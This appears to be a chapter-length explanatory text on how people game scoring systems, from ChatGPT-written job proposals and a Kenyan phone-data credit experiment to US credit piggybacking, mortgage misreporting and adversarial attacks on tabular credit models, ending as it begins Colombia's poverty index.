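Manipulation costs can also change suddenly. If the cost of a fake point fell from 2 to 0.5, applicants would be willing to buy up to 200 points to get a loan, and the lender would need a cutoff of 800 to keep out the applicant at 599. Assuming scores can go that high, the lender could still avoid every bad loan. But the social burden would rise from 25.5 to about 75, so cheaper faking would raise costs for honest borrowers. If faking cost nothing, no cutoff would keep out unqualified applicants.

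Something close to this happened to job applications after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a brief written proposal. The employers are people rather than models, but they use a proposal as a model uses a feature. Tailoring a proposal to a job took effort, and in the paper's account able workers found this easier, so a tailored proposal was a sign of ability. The theory goes back to Michael Spence's work of 1973. The signal is useful here because how hard it is to produce depends on ability, whereas in Hu and colleagues' model that difficulty depends on wealth, which makes the rule unfair.

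The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the worker seemed to have read the job description. They combined the grades into a score from 0 to 18, giving double weight to the five criteria about tailoring. A proposal that was almost entirely a copy of another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and submitting the application. Before ChatGPT this averaged about a minute and a half, so even then the signal took little effort.

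Employers nevertheless valued higher-scoring proposals. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as a $26 price cut, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the equivalent was about $15. The timing fits the explanation, since the average score was steady until April 2023, when the site introduced its own tool for writing proposals, and then rose sharply. Proposals written with the tool averaged 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

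The proposals also stopped predicting good work. Before ChatGPT, a hired worker with a better proposal was more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but in the later period the relationship was indistinguishable from zero. The time a worker had spent on the application still predicted a good result almost as well as before, but employers can't see that time and could no longer infer it from the proposal. Galdin and Silbert have ratings only for workers who got the job, just as a lender has repayment records only for applicants it accepted. They argue that this probably made the early proposals look less informative than they were.

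These comparisons can't separate the loss of the signal from the other effects of language models on the market for coding work. The average job, for instance, drew 29 applications in the earlier period and 63 in the later one. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to the data from before ChatGPT and simulated the same market without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, while employers' overall gains hardly changed, because paying less made up for hiring weaker workers.

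The simulation assumes that proposals become worthless, but employers in 2024 were still willing to pay something for a better one, so the figures describe the market as it might become more than as it was then. Able workers lose in the simulation partly because they tend to have higher costs and cannot easily compete on price. Employers also have little else to judge them by, since reputation and the other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability.

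## A phone-data scoring experiment in Kenya

To plan for faking, a lender has to know how hard it is for applicants to change each feature. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this by paying people in Nairobi to change how they used their phones. They then used the measurements to build scoring rules, which they tested on real people alongside ordinary rules. They knew of no earlier work that had taken the theory this far.

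### Lending on a phone log

In Kenya, people can borrow small sums through an app that records their calls, messages, movements and much else in the background. A model turns these records into a credit score, which the app uses to decide whether to lend. CGAP, an organisation that studies financial services for poor people, estimated in 2018 that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. A typical loan was about $4.80.

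Borrowers produce these records themselves, so they can alter them. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who studied one lender's approvals for several months. He used 30 SIM cards to generate sets of phone data, worked out what the lender's algorithm rewarded, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. He had only black-box access to the algorithm, but each SIM card gave him another way to query it.

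In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named the hope of a larger digital loan among their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile money account. Not all of this is manipulation, since a borrower with savings may be a safer customer. But *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that several lenders restricted their lending after experiencing manipulation.

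### Paying people to change their habits

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid rewards instead. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 adults with smartphones and install an app that captured over 1,000 indicators, such as the number of texts a person sent and the phone's average battery level. Every Wednesday the app offered each participant a new "challenge", and the participant received the earnings by mobile money a week later.

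In some weeks the challenge was to do nothing special, which showed how participants used their phones without rewards. In others, the app offered a random rate of pay for a single behaviour. One participant might get 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call, up to a limit of 250 shillings (a shilling was then worth about one US cent). Some rates were negative, so a participant might lose money by making calls. Because the researchers assigned these offers at random, they could attribute differences in behaviour to the payments rather than to differences between participants.

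The second stage ran from November 2019 to January 2020 and more closely resembled credit scoring. In a typical challenge, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as high earners. Other challenges offered money for being classified as intelligent, married or skilled with technology. The app used one of two rules, which the researchers had fitted to the earlier data. The standard rule came from LASSO, a common form of linear regression that drops weak features. The robust rule also accounted for the measured costs of faking.

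Some participants, again chosen at random, learned only what the app was guessing. Others saw the rule in plain language, with sliders that let them calculate what they would earn. The robust rule for income, for example, was roughly 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

The payment rose gradually with the score, whereas the loan in the worked game had a cutoff. As in the basic version of that game, nobody could improve, because extra phone calls could not change the fact about the person that the app was guessing.

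### How far a person will go

Suppose a rule pays β cents for each text. A participant who would normally send x texts a week considers sending d more. She gains βd, and Björkegren and colleagues assume that the extra texts cost her ½cd² in money and trouble. The square means that each additional text is more of a nuisance than the last. The first few cost almost nothing, but by the time she has sent d extra texts, one more costs her about cd. She stops when that equals the payment:

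cd = β, so d = β/c

With many features, x becomes the list of everything she would normally do, β the list of payments, and C a table of costs. Her behaviour under the rule, x*, is then:

x* = x + C⁻¹β

Multiplying by C⁻¹, the inverse of the table, is the equivalent of dividing by c. The table can also record whether faking one feature makes another easier or harder to fake. The data showed signs of such side effects. For example, each cent offered for a missed incoming call led to roughly four extra outgoing texts, perhaps because people texted their friends to ask for a call. Most estimates of these effects were too imprecise to use, so the researchers set them to zero and divided each payment by its own feature's cost.

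The table below gives some of the estimated costs. The last column applies the formula to a payment of one cent.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost c (cents per action squared) | Extra actions a week for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
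| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were easier to fake than calls, as one would expect, since they cost less to send. Incoming calls were more than twice as hard to fake as outgoing ones, because somebody else has to make them. Incoming texts were only slightly harder to fake than outgoing ones, presumably because a friend will send a few dozen if asked. Features that summarise a pattern, such as how much a person's evening texting varies from day to day, were much harder to manipulate than simple counts.

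The highest costs in the full list are in the millions or more. They show little more than that people hardly responded to the rewards, and the estimation method pushes costs up where the data are weak. The raw responses are easier to interpret. A cent of reward changed the number of texts sent 49 times as much as the number of people called during working hours.

People also differed in how easily they could game the system. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than the rest, but most of the variation was unrelated to any characteristic the researchers had recorded. Overall, a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change her behaviour as a person at the 10th.

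### A rule that expects faking

Ordinary regression chooses a base payment α and weights β to minimise the average squared gap between the payment the operator would like to make, y, and the payment the rule makes:

standard rule: minimise the average of (y − α − β′x)²

The prime tells the reader to multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. The robust rule replaces normal behaviour with the behaviour that the rule will provoke:

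robust rule: minimise the average of (y − α − β′(x + C⁻¹β))²

The weights now appear twice, because putting a weight on the number of texts both uses that number as evidence and pays people to send more texts.

Gaming does harm because people differ in their ability to do it. If everybody responded to a payment of one cent a text by sending 29 more, the operator could lower the base payment by 29 cents and rank people exactly as before. Suppose instead that each person has a gaming ability γ, so that she sends γβ/c extra texts and earns an extra γβ²/c for them. At one cent a text, a person with an ability of 1 earns 29 cents from the extra texts and a person with an ability of 2 earns 57. The gap between them does not reflect their incomes, and changing the base payment cannot remove it. For calls paid at one cent each, the same gap is only 2 cents.

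The formula also explains why the robust rule usually keeps a fakeable feature but gives it less weight. If the operator halves the weight on texts, it loses half of what texts contributed to its guess, but the noise from faking falls to a quarter, because β is squared. In the standard rule for income, each outgoing text reduced the payment by 0.395 cents and each outgoing call raised it by 0.625 cents. The robust rule cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters, to 0.107, but cut the weight on outgoing calls only to 0.542. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to fake.

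In this experiment, the operator's defence also reduces wasted effort, because the robust rule's smaller weights leave people less to gain from faking. In the worked game, by contrast, the lender protected itself by raising the cutoff, which made good borrowers spend more. Based on the estimated costs, a typical person would put about 2.7 cents' worth of effort into faking each week under the standard income rule, and about 0.6 cents' worth under the robust rule.

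Faking can help the operator when the people it wants to pay are also the ones who find faking easiest, because their faking helps to identify them, much as a carefully tailored proposal once identified an able freelancer. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) simulates this case. The standard rule's squared error fell from 24.6 to 20.5 once people began to fake. The robust method was given information about who found faking easy in the simulation, so it could use this pattern to reduce the error to 10.4.

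### Hidden and disclosed rules

The researchers measured each rule's error in dollars, as the typical gap between what the app paid a person and what it would have paid with accurate information about her. They used the root mean squared error, which gives large gaps extra weight. The table pools results across all the characteristics the app predicted.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
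|---|---|---|
| Weeks with no reward for any behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Model's prediction for a disclosed rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual result, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual result, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When the rules were hidden, the standard and robust rules were about equally accurate. Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. With both rules disclosed, the robust rule was more accurate by 51 cents, a difference that chance would be unlikely to produce (p = 0.021). For income alone the difference was 19 cents, which chance could easily have produced, given fewer than a hundred observations for each disclosed rule.

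Björkegren and colleagues put the performance loss from disclosure with a robust rule at 9.3%, comparing the disclosed robust rule with the hidden standard rule. This comparison is relevant to an operator that now keeps an ordinary rule secret and is considering switching to a robust rule and publishing it. Compared with its own performance when hidden, the robust rule lost about 11%. By either measure, the operator avoids at least half of the loss that publishing the standard rule would have caused.

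Secrecy worked in the experiment partly because people guessed badly. Across all the rules, 61% of the estimated changes among participants who did not know the weights went in the unrewarded direction. Participants who saw the weights moved in the rewarded direction 75% of the time. When the app offered money for looking like a high earner but hid the weights, participants made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts on average, although the rule paid for calls and charged for texts. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the hidden challenges gave people little chance to learn, whereas real borrowers can apply again, compare experiences and notice what works. By design, nobody who had seen the rule for a characteristic later faced a hidden challenge for the same one.

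The prediction of $7.78 was far too pessimistic. Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by only about a fifth of what the model had forecast. The forecast for the robust rules was close. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method succeeds by avoiding rules that would invite heavy faking, even though it can't predict exactly how heavy the faking would be. An operator with only rough cost estimates can therefore still benefit from the method. But an operator that uses such a model to decide whether to publish its existing rule could overestimate the harm and keep the rule secret unnecessarily.

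Rough estimates of the costs may be of some use. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers and a few experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs, at 0.30. In a simulation, an income rule built on the guesses still achieved about four fifths of the improvement possible with the measured costs, but a similar rule for intelligence achieved none of it.

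Operators often take the cruder approach of leaving out any feature that looks easy to fake. In simulations of predicting income, a rule using only the hardest-to-fake half of the features did almost as well as the robust rule, with an error of $3.60 against $3.59. For intelligence, it did slightly worse than the standard rule, which has no protection against faking, because the easily faked features had carried useful information. The experiment therefore supports measuring how hard each feature is to fake more than it supports any particular way of using those measurements.

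### Retraining in circles

Many operators would skip the measurements and retrain instead. In the worked game, retraining gradually raised the cutoff until it stopped at a poor value. Björkegren and colleagues give a simulated example in which retraining never converges.

The operator scores people on three features. The first predicts the outcome best but is the easiest to fake, and half the population can fake all three with a tenth of the effort the other half needs. Regression on data that no one has manipulated puts a weight of 3.01 on the first feature and 0.10 on each of the others. The resulting rule has a squared error of 0.25 on those data, but about 4,200 once people respond to it.

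The operator retrains on the new records. Because people have been faking the first feature, its weight drops to roughly zero, and the rule now relies on the other two, with weights of 2.84 and −2.34. People stop faking the first feature, since it now barely affects their score, and start faking the other two. The error is still about 1,500. When the operator retrains again, the first feature is no longer faked and looks like the best predictor, so the weights return almost exactly to their starting values. After a thousand rounds, the process is still alternating between a rule that relies mainly on the first feature and one that relies mainly on the second and third.

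Every version has an error below 2 when the operator tests it on the latest data, but fails when the operator puts it to use. The robust rule has an error of 7.27 on the untouched data, so an operator choosing by past performance would reject it, but its error falls to 6.86 in use.

An operator can stop the alternation by keeping its old data. If it trains each time on everything gathered so far, the error falls to about 10 by the third rule and eventually settles at 7.19, only slightly worse than the robust rule. The catastrophic figures depend on discarding earlier data and on parameters the researchers chose to make faking very damaging. A simulation using the costs measured in Kenya gave milder results. Repeated retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The decline was small for income, but the rule for intelligence ended up less accurate than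 if the operator had never retrained.

### How far the result carries

The phone records predicted people's characteristics poorly, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. For intelligence, the ideal payment was $10 for people who scored above the median on a reasoning test and nothing for everybody else. The standard rule's expected error on unmanipulated data was $4.97, compared with almost exactly $5.00 for paying everyone $5 without looking at their phones. Björkegren and colleagues attribute the weak prediction to a small, fairly uniform group of users observed for a short time. A lender with a stronger model would have more accuracy to lose, and its applicants would have more reason to fake their behavior, because useful features would carry larger weights.

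Participants also had little to gain by faking. The average weekly payout was similar to a typical digital loan, but most of that money did not depend on faking. By the paper's cost estimates, a typical person who saw the standard income rule could raise her payment by only about five cents a week. A loan applicant may get the whole sum or nothing, and one who never intends to repay gains more by faking than one who plans to repay. The experiment had no defaults, so it could not measure that difference.

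Participants saw rules with at most three features, which fitted on a small screen and were easy to follow. Commercial scores can use many more features and may not be linear. A long or irregular formula is harder to exploit but also harder to explain to the person it scores. The researchers compared their method only with a linear one, so it is unclear how much it would add to a more flexible model.

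Some choices in the study probably made the standard rule look worse than it would on average. The researchers selected characteristics for the second stage partly because the two rules differed on them, and they acknowledge that such characteristics may be unusually sensitive to manipulation. One was the number of texts a person had sent in her first week, which makes a rule likely to rely on the feature that is easiest to fake. The study also lost data to server failures, including one week of the second stage.

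The loss of accuracy from disclosure is less certain than the robust rule's advantage. During the first stage, the researchers had already paid some participants for behaviours that later appeared in their rules. When they left those cases out, the robust rule still did better with both rules disclosed, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68 for the standard rule. But the standard rule's error was higher when it was hidden, at $5.12, so this subsample shows no loss from disclosure. The hidden figure is very imprecise, which makes it poor evidence that openness helps. In the July 2023 revision of Björkegren and colleagues' earlier version, the estimated loss was 17% for the standard rule and 6% for the robust one, so the percentages also depend on how the researchers handled the data.

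Nobody in the experiment resembled the man with the 30 SIM cards. He had months to study one lender and $30,000 to gain, and he could spread the work over many false customers. A lender that measured how hard it was for ordinary borrowers to manipulate their data would learn how they respond to its rule, but it would badly overestimate how hard faking was for him.

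## Credit and mortgage applications in the United States

American borrowers have far more at stake than the phone users in Nairobi, and researchers can study their behavior in real loan records. When someone applies for a credit card or a mortgage, the lender usually buys a report on her from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records from banks and card issuers, along with a score computed from that report. The best known is the FICO score, which Fair Isaac introduced in 1989. The lender also uses information the applicant provides, such as her income and savings. She can write whatever she likes on the form, but she can change the bureau's record only by changing something about her accounts.

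### Timing a payment, trimming a loan

Credit scores depend partly on how much of their card limits borrowers are using. Card issuers usually report balances once a month, so a borrower who pays just before the report looks less indebted than one who spends the same amount and pays a week later. Timing payments this way is legal, and the reported balances are accurate.

The share of their credit limits that people use matters a good deal to their scores. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a study by three Federal Reserve Board economists, reports average values of VantageScore, a rival to FICO that then ran from 501 to 990. Among people with no access to anyone else's account, those using less than a quarter of their limits averaged 851, and those using at least three quarters averaged 626. A well-timed payment would add far less than this 225-point difference,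 because people with low balances also differ from the others in many other ways.

Borrowers also respond to rules about loan size. The federal disaster loan programme requires households to pledge their homes as collateral if they borrow more than a certain amount. *The Cost of Consumer Collateral* (Collier, Ellis and Keys, 2023) uses the bunching of loans at this threshold to estimate how much borrowers would give up to avoid the requirement. The median borrower would forgo 40% of the loan, or $20,000 of a $50,000 loan. Borrowers who stay below the threshold are not deceiving the government, because their loans really are smaller. But the paper also estimates that collateral reduces defaults by 36%, so the programme loses some protection when borrowers avoid pledging it.

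### Borrowed histories

A cardholder can name another person as an *authorised user*, who may spend on the account but has no legal duty to pay the bill. The account's whole history then appears on that person's credit record, including the years before she joined. For example, a student added to a card that her mother has paid on time for twenty years immediately has those twenty years of payments on her own record.

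The law helped make this possible. Since 1975 the Federal Reserve's Regulation B has required lenders to report accounts on which a spouse is an authorised user, and to consider them when the spouse applies for credit. Women had complained that they could not get credit because the bureaus listed joint accounts under their husbands' names alone. But lenders generally reported every authorised user without marking which ones were spouses, so a scoring company that wanted to count spouses had to count every authorised user.

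In 2007, companies began charging customers a fee to be added as authorized users to strangers' credit card accounts, a practice known as piggybacking. The account holder received a share of the fee. The customer received neither a card nor the account number, so she could not charge purchases to the account. Her credit record improved, although she was no more likely to repay a loan. As of 2010, the Federal Trade Commission had taken no action against these companies.

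Lenders complained to Fair Isaac about piggybacking, according to American Banker's *Crackdown on piggybacking creates unintentional woes*, and asked for a defence against it. In June 2007 the company announced a complete one: its next score, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts, as the property news service Inman (2007) reported. This conflicted with a rule that protected married women by requiring lenders to consider a spouse's credit. Several banks told the company that they relied on the FICO score to comply with that rule, according to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*. The following year Fair Isaac announced that the new score would count the accounts after all, with added technology to reduce the effect of deliberate tampering.

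Avery and colleagues estimated how much a rented credit history could raise a person's score. They used about 232,000 credit records from June 2003 and a scoring model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate commercial ones. Its scores are percentiles, so a quarter of people score 25 or less. They added an imaginary card to every record, opened in March 1987, with a $15,000 limit, a balance of $1 and no late payments. Scores rose by 6.9 points on average. The average rose by 22.4 points, from 37.9, for people whose oldest account was less than two years old, and from 44.6 to 64.0 for those with at most two accounts of their own.

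More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the riskiest class, moved up at least one class. About half of those with at most two accounts did, but only about 8% of those with two or more late payments in the past two years. A rented history therefore helps people with short records much more than it helps people with bad ones, although the companies marketed it to people with bad credit.

These gains are near the maximum, because the imaginary card was older and had a higher credit limit than most real ones. The study also did not measure how many people rent credit histories, a number that is difficult or impossible to determine from the bureaus' data.

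Ignoring authorised-user accounts would have made lenders' predictions only slightly less accurate overall. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without these accounts, a standard measure of how well it separates good payers from bad ones fell from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss was generally larger for people with few accounts or short histories, who also have the most to gain from renting a place on a stranger's account. A place on her mother's account is some evidence about a new borrower's finances, since her mother may help her if she gets into difficulty, but the bureau can't distinguish it from a place on a stranger's account, which is no evidence at all. The records date from before the rental companies appeared, so the study can't show how much the trade reduced the predictive value of these accounts.

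Some people get a good credit history free through a parent or spouse. About 40% of white people in the sample were authorised users on at least one account, compared with 20% of Black people. But adding the imaginary card raised Black people's scores by 7.5 points on average and white people's by 5.5. Piggybacking companies were selling the same advantage that families gave for free, which makes it harder to say whether a fair score should ignore the paid accounts or the family ones.

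### Overstated assets and income

Mortgage applicants also state their savings and other assets. Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found that significantly more borrowers reported assets just above a round number than just below it. There is no obvious reason for the true totals to cluster this way.

This pattern lets researchers study lying without identifying individual liars. If everyone told the truth, people who reported slightly over, for example, $100,000 should resemble people who reported slightly under it, and should fall behind on their mortgages about as often. In Garmaise's data, borrowers above the thresholds were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, a large difference given that the average delinquency rate was 20%. Among applicants whose assets nobody had verified, the difference was more than 40 points.

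Some of the people just above a threshold really had the money, so the misreporters were probably even worse risks than these differences suggest. The lie itself probably didn't cause the missed payments, because slightly exaggerating savings hardly changes what a borrower can afford. It seems more likely that people who invent a figure are already short of money. The form doesn't show whether the borrower or a broker chose the figure. Garmaise found that misreporting was most common in areas with low financial literacy or low social capital, which would fit either explanation.

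A lender could treat a figure just above a round number as a warning sign. But this would penalise honest applicants who happened to have $101,000, and the signal would weaken once people who misreport learned to choose less round numbers.

Before the financial crisis, many lenders also offered "low-doc" mortgages, which required little or no proof of income. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida, in *Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection in the Mortgage Market*, found that most of the additional risk in these loans came from borrowers who could have proved their income but chose not to. These borrowers were also more likely to exaggerate it. Economists call this adverse selection, where an offer attracts the customers who are worst for the seller. A lender could therefore learn something about an applicant's risk from her choice of a low-doc loan, even before reading her application.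 New regulations have since nearly eliminated such loans, which has probably made borrowing harder for honest self-employed people with irregular incomes.

### Forged documents

Once a lender requires proof of income, an applicant who wants to overstate hers needs false documents. Knowingly misstating income on a mortgage application is already a federal crime, and a forged payslip makes it hard to claim that the figure was an honest mistake. Document checks therefore raise the manipulation cost by an amount that depends on the price of a convincing forgery and the chance of getting caught. Image-generating models have presumably lowered that price, much as ChatGPT made tailored cover letters easier to produce. A lender can avoid judging whether a document looks genuine by getting the figures directly from the employer, the bank or the tax authority.

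Forgeries also contaminate the data used to train later models. Garmaise found a much larger difference for unverified assets, so a lender has good reason to trust verified figures more. But if a forged payslip gets through and the borrower defaults, the lender records a default by someone with a verified income. A model retrained on enough of these cases will give less weight to verified income, even when an honest applicant's documents are real.

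### When lenders changed their behaviour

Models that predict default can also fail when borrowers have not changed their behaviour. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) studied subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006 that lenders had *securitised*, or bundled together and sold to investors. The investors saw only a few facts about each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. As securitisation grew, lenders came to set interest rates using only these facts, ignoring everything else they could have learned about a borrower.

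The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, an article about this research, says lenders had stopped finding out things such as whether the borrower's job was secure and whether she had large expenses coming up. Suppose 100 people have a credit score of 620, and 20 of them would default. A loan officer who interviews them all spots 10 of the 20 and turns them away. The lender then records 10 defaults in 90 loans, or 11%. Later the lender sells its loans to investors who never ask about interviews, so it stops interviewing applicants and lends to all 100. Now 20% default, although the applicants are the same. A model fitted to the earlier records would predict 11%, because those records left out the people the loan officer had refused.

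In the 2009 version of the paper, Rajan and colleagues found that a model fitted when securitisation was low later underpredicted defaults, especially for borrowers with little documentation, low credit scores or large loans relative to the value of their houses. What a loan officer could learn in person mattered most for these borrowers. Rajan and colleagues present their finding as an example of a problem the economist Robert Lucas warned about in the 1970s, that statistical relationships may break down when a change of policy gives people new incentives.

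Here the lenders, not the borrowers, changed their behaviour. They scored borrowers, but investors also judged them, and they supplied loans that looked good on the features investors checked. Ambrose and colleagues also name the fall in house prices between 2007 and 2009 as one of the primary causes of the defaults in those years, so lenders' behaviour explains only part of what went wrong. But banks did contribute to the failure of their own models, so lying applicants were not solely to blame.

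### Prices instead of distances

Security researchers have attacked credit models in the laboratory. At first they set a fixed limit on the total change to an application, as they had with images. Adding up the changes makes sense for an image because every number measures the brightness or colour of a point. It makes less sense for a loan application, which is *tabular data*, a row of different kinds of fields such as age, income and type of housing.

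Distance is a poor measure of how hard it is to alter a credit application, because an applicant can change her email address in a minute but can't change her age. Researchers often rescale every number to run from 0 to 1, but the size of a step then depends on the other applicants in the dataset. One widely used set of loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, includes a borrower with a stated income of $8.7 million. With her included, a step of 0.1 in income is about $870,000, almost twelve times the average borrower's income. Removing everyone above $250,000 reduces the same step to $25,000.

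Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace the distance with a price. Let F be the model's decision, y the correct answer and c(x, x′) the manipulation cost, now in dollars. Their first kind of attacker has a fixed budget ε:

find x′ with F(x′) ≠ y, subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε

This attacker would spend as much to obtain $5,000 as to obtain $500,000. The second kind also considers the gain g, which for a loan is the amount borrowed, and attacks only if the profit is at least τ:

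find x′ with F(x′) ≠ y, subject to g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

The most this attacker will spend is g − τ, which rises with the size of the loan. Kireev and colleagues also drop the usual requirement that the true answer stay the same after the change, since an attacker with an affordable way to get the loan is a threat either way, so their model doesn't distinguish manipulation from improvement.

The attack algorithm starts from a real application and tries changing one field at a time. It keeps the change that raises the model's score most per dollar, and repeats this until the decision flips or the budget runs out. It has no access to the model's internals, but it receives the numerical score for every application it tries.

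The researchers tested this on about 300,000 loan applications from the lender Home Credit. They assumed that an attacker could alter 28 of the 33 features they used, at prices they estimated or chose as examples:

| Change | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Email address, or the day or hour of applying | $0.10 |
| Phone number | $10 |
| Papers altered for a while, such as a car's registered owner | $100 |
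| Education or family status, by forgery or a permanent change | $1,000 |
| Each extra dollar of income | $1 |
| One borrowed credit history | $10,000 |

In Kireev and colleagues' model, each borrowed history moves a credit score halfway to the maximum of 1, so raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95. They acknowledge that this isn't fully realistic. In the Federal Reserve simulation, the benefit of a borrowed history depended on why the score was low, and people who had recently paid late gained little.

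The lender could protect itself completely by ignoring all 28 features, but its model's accuracy would fall from 68% to 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Kireev and colleagues instead used *adversarial training*, which generates attacks during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Training against fixed-budget attackers did little to stop profit-seeking ones, and in one setting left them better off than no defence. Training against profit-seekers worked better because it concentrates protection on the applications most worth faking. Even a weak version, designed to stop only attackers who required a profit of $1 million, cut the success rate of attacks by 40% without reducing accuracy.

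The defender doesn't need exact prices, because the protection still holds if faking costs more than the defender assumed. But the defender must not overestimate them, and some of the prices in the table look high. If nobody checks the form, for example, an applicant can overstate their income at no cost.

### Four attacks on Lending Club loans

A more recent study again uses distance but limits which fields the attacker may change. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer on Lending Club data, which cover about 396,000 loans that borrowers either repaid or defaulted on. Attackers could change income, debt-to-income ratio, card balances and the share of card limits in use. In one of the four attacks, they could also change the loan's stated purpose and the borrower's postcode.

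Two attacks, FGSM and PGD, use the model's internal calculations to find the direction of change that most improves the score. FGSM takes one step and PGD takes forty small ones, within a limit of 0.1 per rescaled field. A third attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. A fourth, "salt-and-pepper" noise, sets some values to their minimum or maximum without using the model.

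The table gives the percentage of actual defaulters that the transformer flagged. PGD's results are almost identical to FGSM's. The adversarially trained versions learned from a mixture of 80% ordinary records and 20% altered ones.

| Trained on | Unaltered records | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records only | 76% | 66% | 51% | 74% |
| Some records altered by FGSM | 68% | 94% | 65% | 66% |
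| Some records altered by a mix of attacks | 75% | 95% | 76% | 73% |

DeepFool did the most damage to the ordinary transformer, which then missed about half of the defaulters. Training on FGSM examples helped greatly against FGSM, somewhat against DeepFool and not at all against salt-and-pepper noise. Training on a mixture gave the most balanced protection. Niewzwaag and colleagues found the same pattern on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender, but the models were markedly worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones on that data.

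The 94% looks too good, since the model catches more defaulters when they cheat than when they are honest. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts the changeable fields by a fixed amount and that the trained model learns to recognise the shift. Probably only defaulters' records were shifted, because the models accepted exactly the same share of good borrowers with and without the attack. In practice, good borrowers also try to look better, and a model that had learned to treat this as a sign of default would reject them.

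The same training made the model more lenient towards ordinary applicants. Its overall accuracy on unaltered records rose from 82% to 85%, but it caught fewer of the honest defaulters, who cost a lender the most.

### How closely the attacks resemble applicants

Niewzwaag and colleagues call their attacks stylised, and the comparison with real borrowers supports this. Three of the four need access to the model's internal workings, which applicants don't have. Kireev and colleagues' attacker needs less access, but is still allowed to try thousands of versions of an application and see a score for each. A real applicant typically learns only whether the lender accepted her, and the bureau records every lender's inquiry about her, so there is a record of repeated attempts.

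The altered records can also be internally inconsistent. Overstating income lowers an applicant's ratio of debt to income, but the attacks change the two separately. Card balances come from the credit bureau, so an applicant has to pay down a card to change them, which may be the improvement a lender wants. The attacks also do not change Lending Club's risk grade or interest rate, which are inputs to the model. A lie about income in the original application might have changed the grade.

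Salt-and-pepper noise is the least like an applicant's lies, because it made the ordinary models predict more defaults, whereas applicants lie to look less risky. It is closer to a data-entry error. DeepFool's small changes are more like those of an applicant who exaggerates just enough to qualify, except that the applicant has to guess where the boundary is. People who guess seem to choose round numbers, but there is no reason to expect an algorithm to do so.

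Kireev and colleagues come closest to modeling real applicants, because they assign a cost to each change and include borrowed credit histories. But they count the whole loan as the attacker's profit, which makes sense only if the attacker never intends to repay. By this measure, successful attacks on the undefended models were worth $400,000 to $600,000 on average. A family that rounds up the savings figure on its mortgage application gets the use of a house but still owes the money, so it would spend much less on deception. A lender that trained its model against attackers who never intend to repay would be preparing for a rare and expensive kind of fraud, while the borrowers in Garmaise's study only had to write down a different number.

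Both studies also keep the set of applicants fixed. In the low-doc market, much of the harm came from which borrowers chose these loans, and a test that alters existing applications cannot reproduce that selection.

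## Publishing the scoring rule: Colombia's poverty index and Europe's credit scores

In the Kenyan experiment, disclosing the scoring rule made it moderately less accurate, but participants had only small sums to gain. People had far more to gain in Colombia in the late 1990s, when the government gave local officials the formula that decided which families could get subsidised health insurance. The formula awarded fixed points and involved no machine learning, but a learned model would have given people the same reasons to cheat.

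### A jump at 47

Colombia used a survey called the Census of the Poor, or SISBEN, to decide who needed help. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and asked about housing, utilities, schooling and income. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for the insurance and, after 2002, for various other programmes. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

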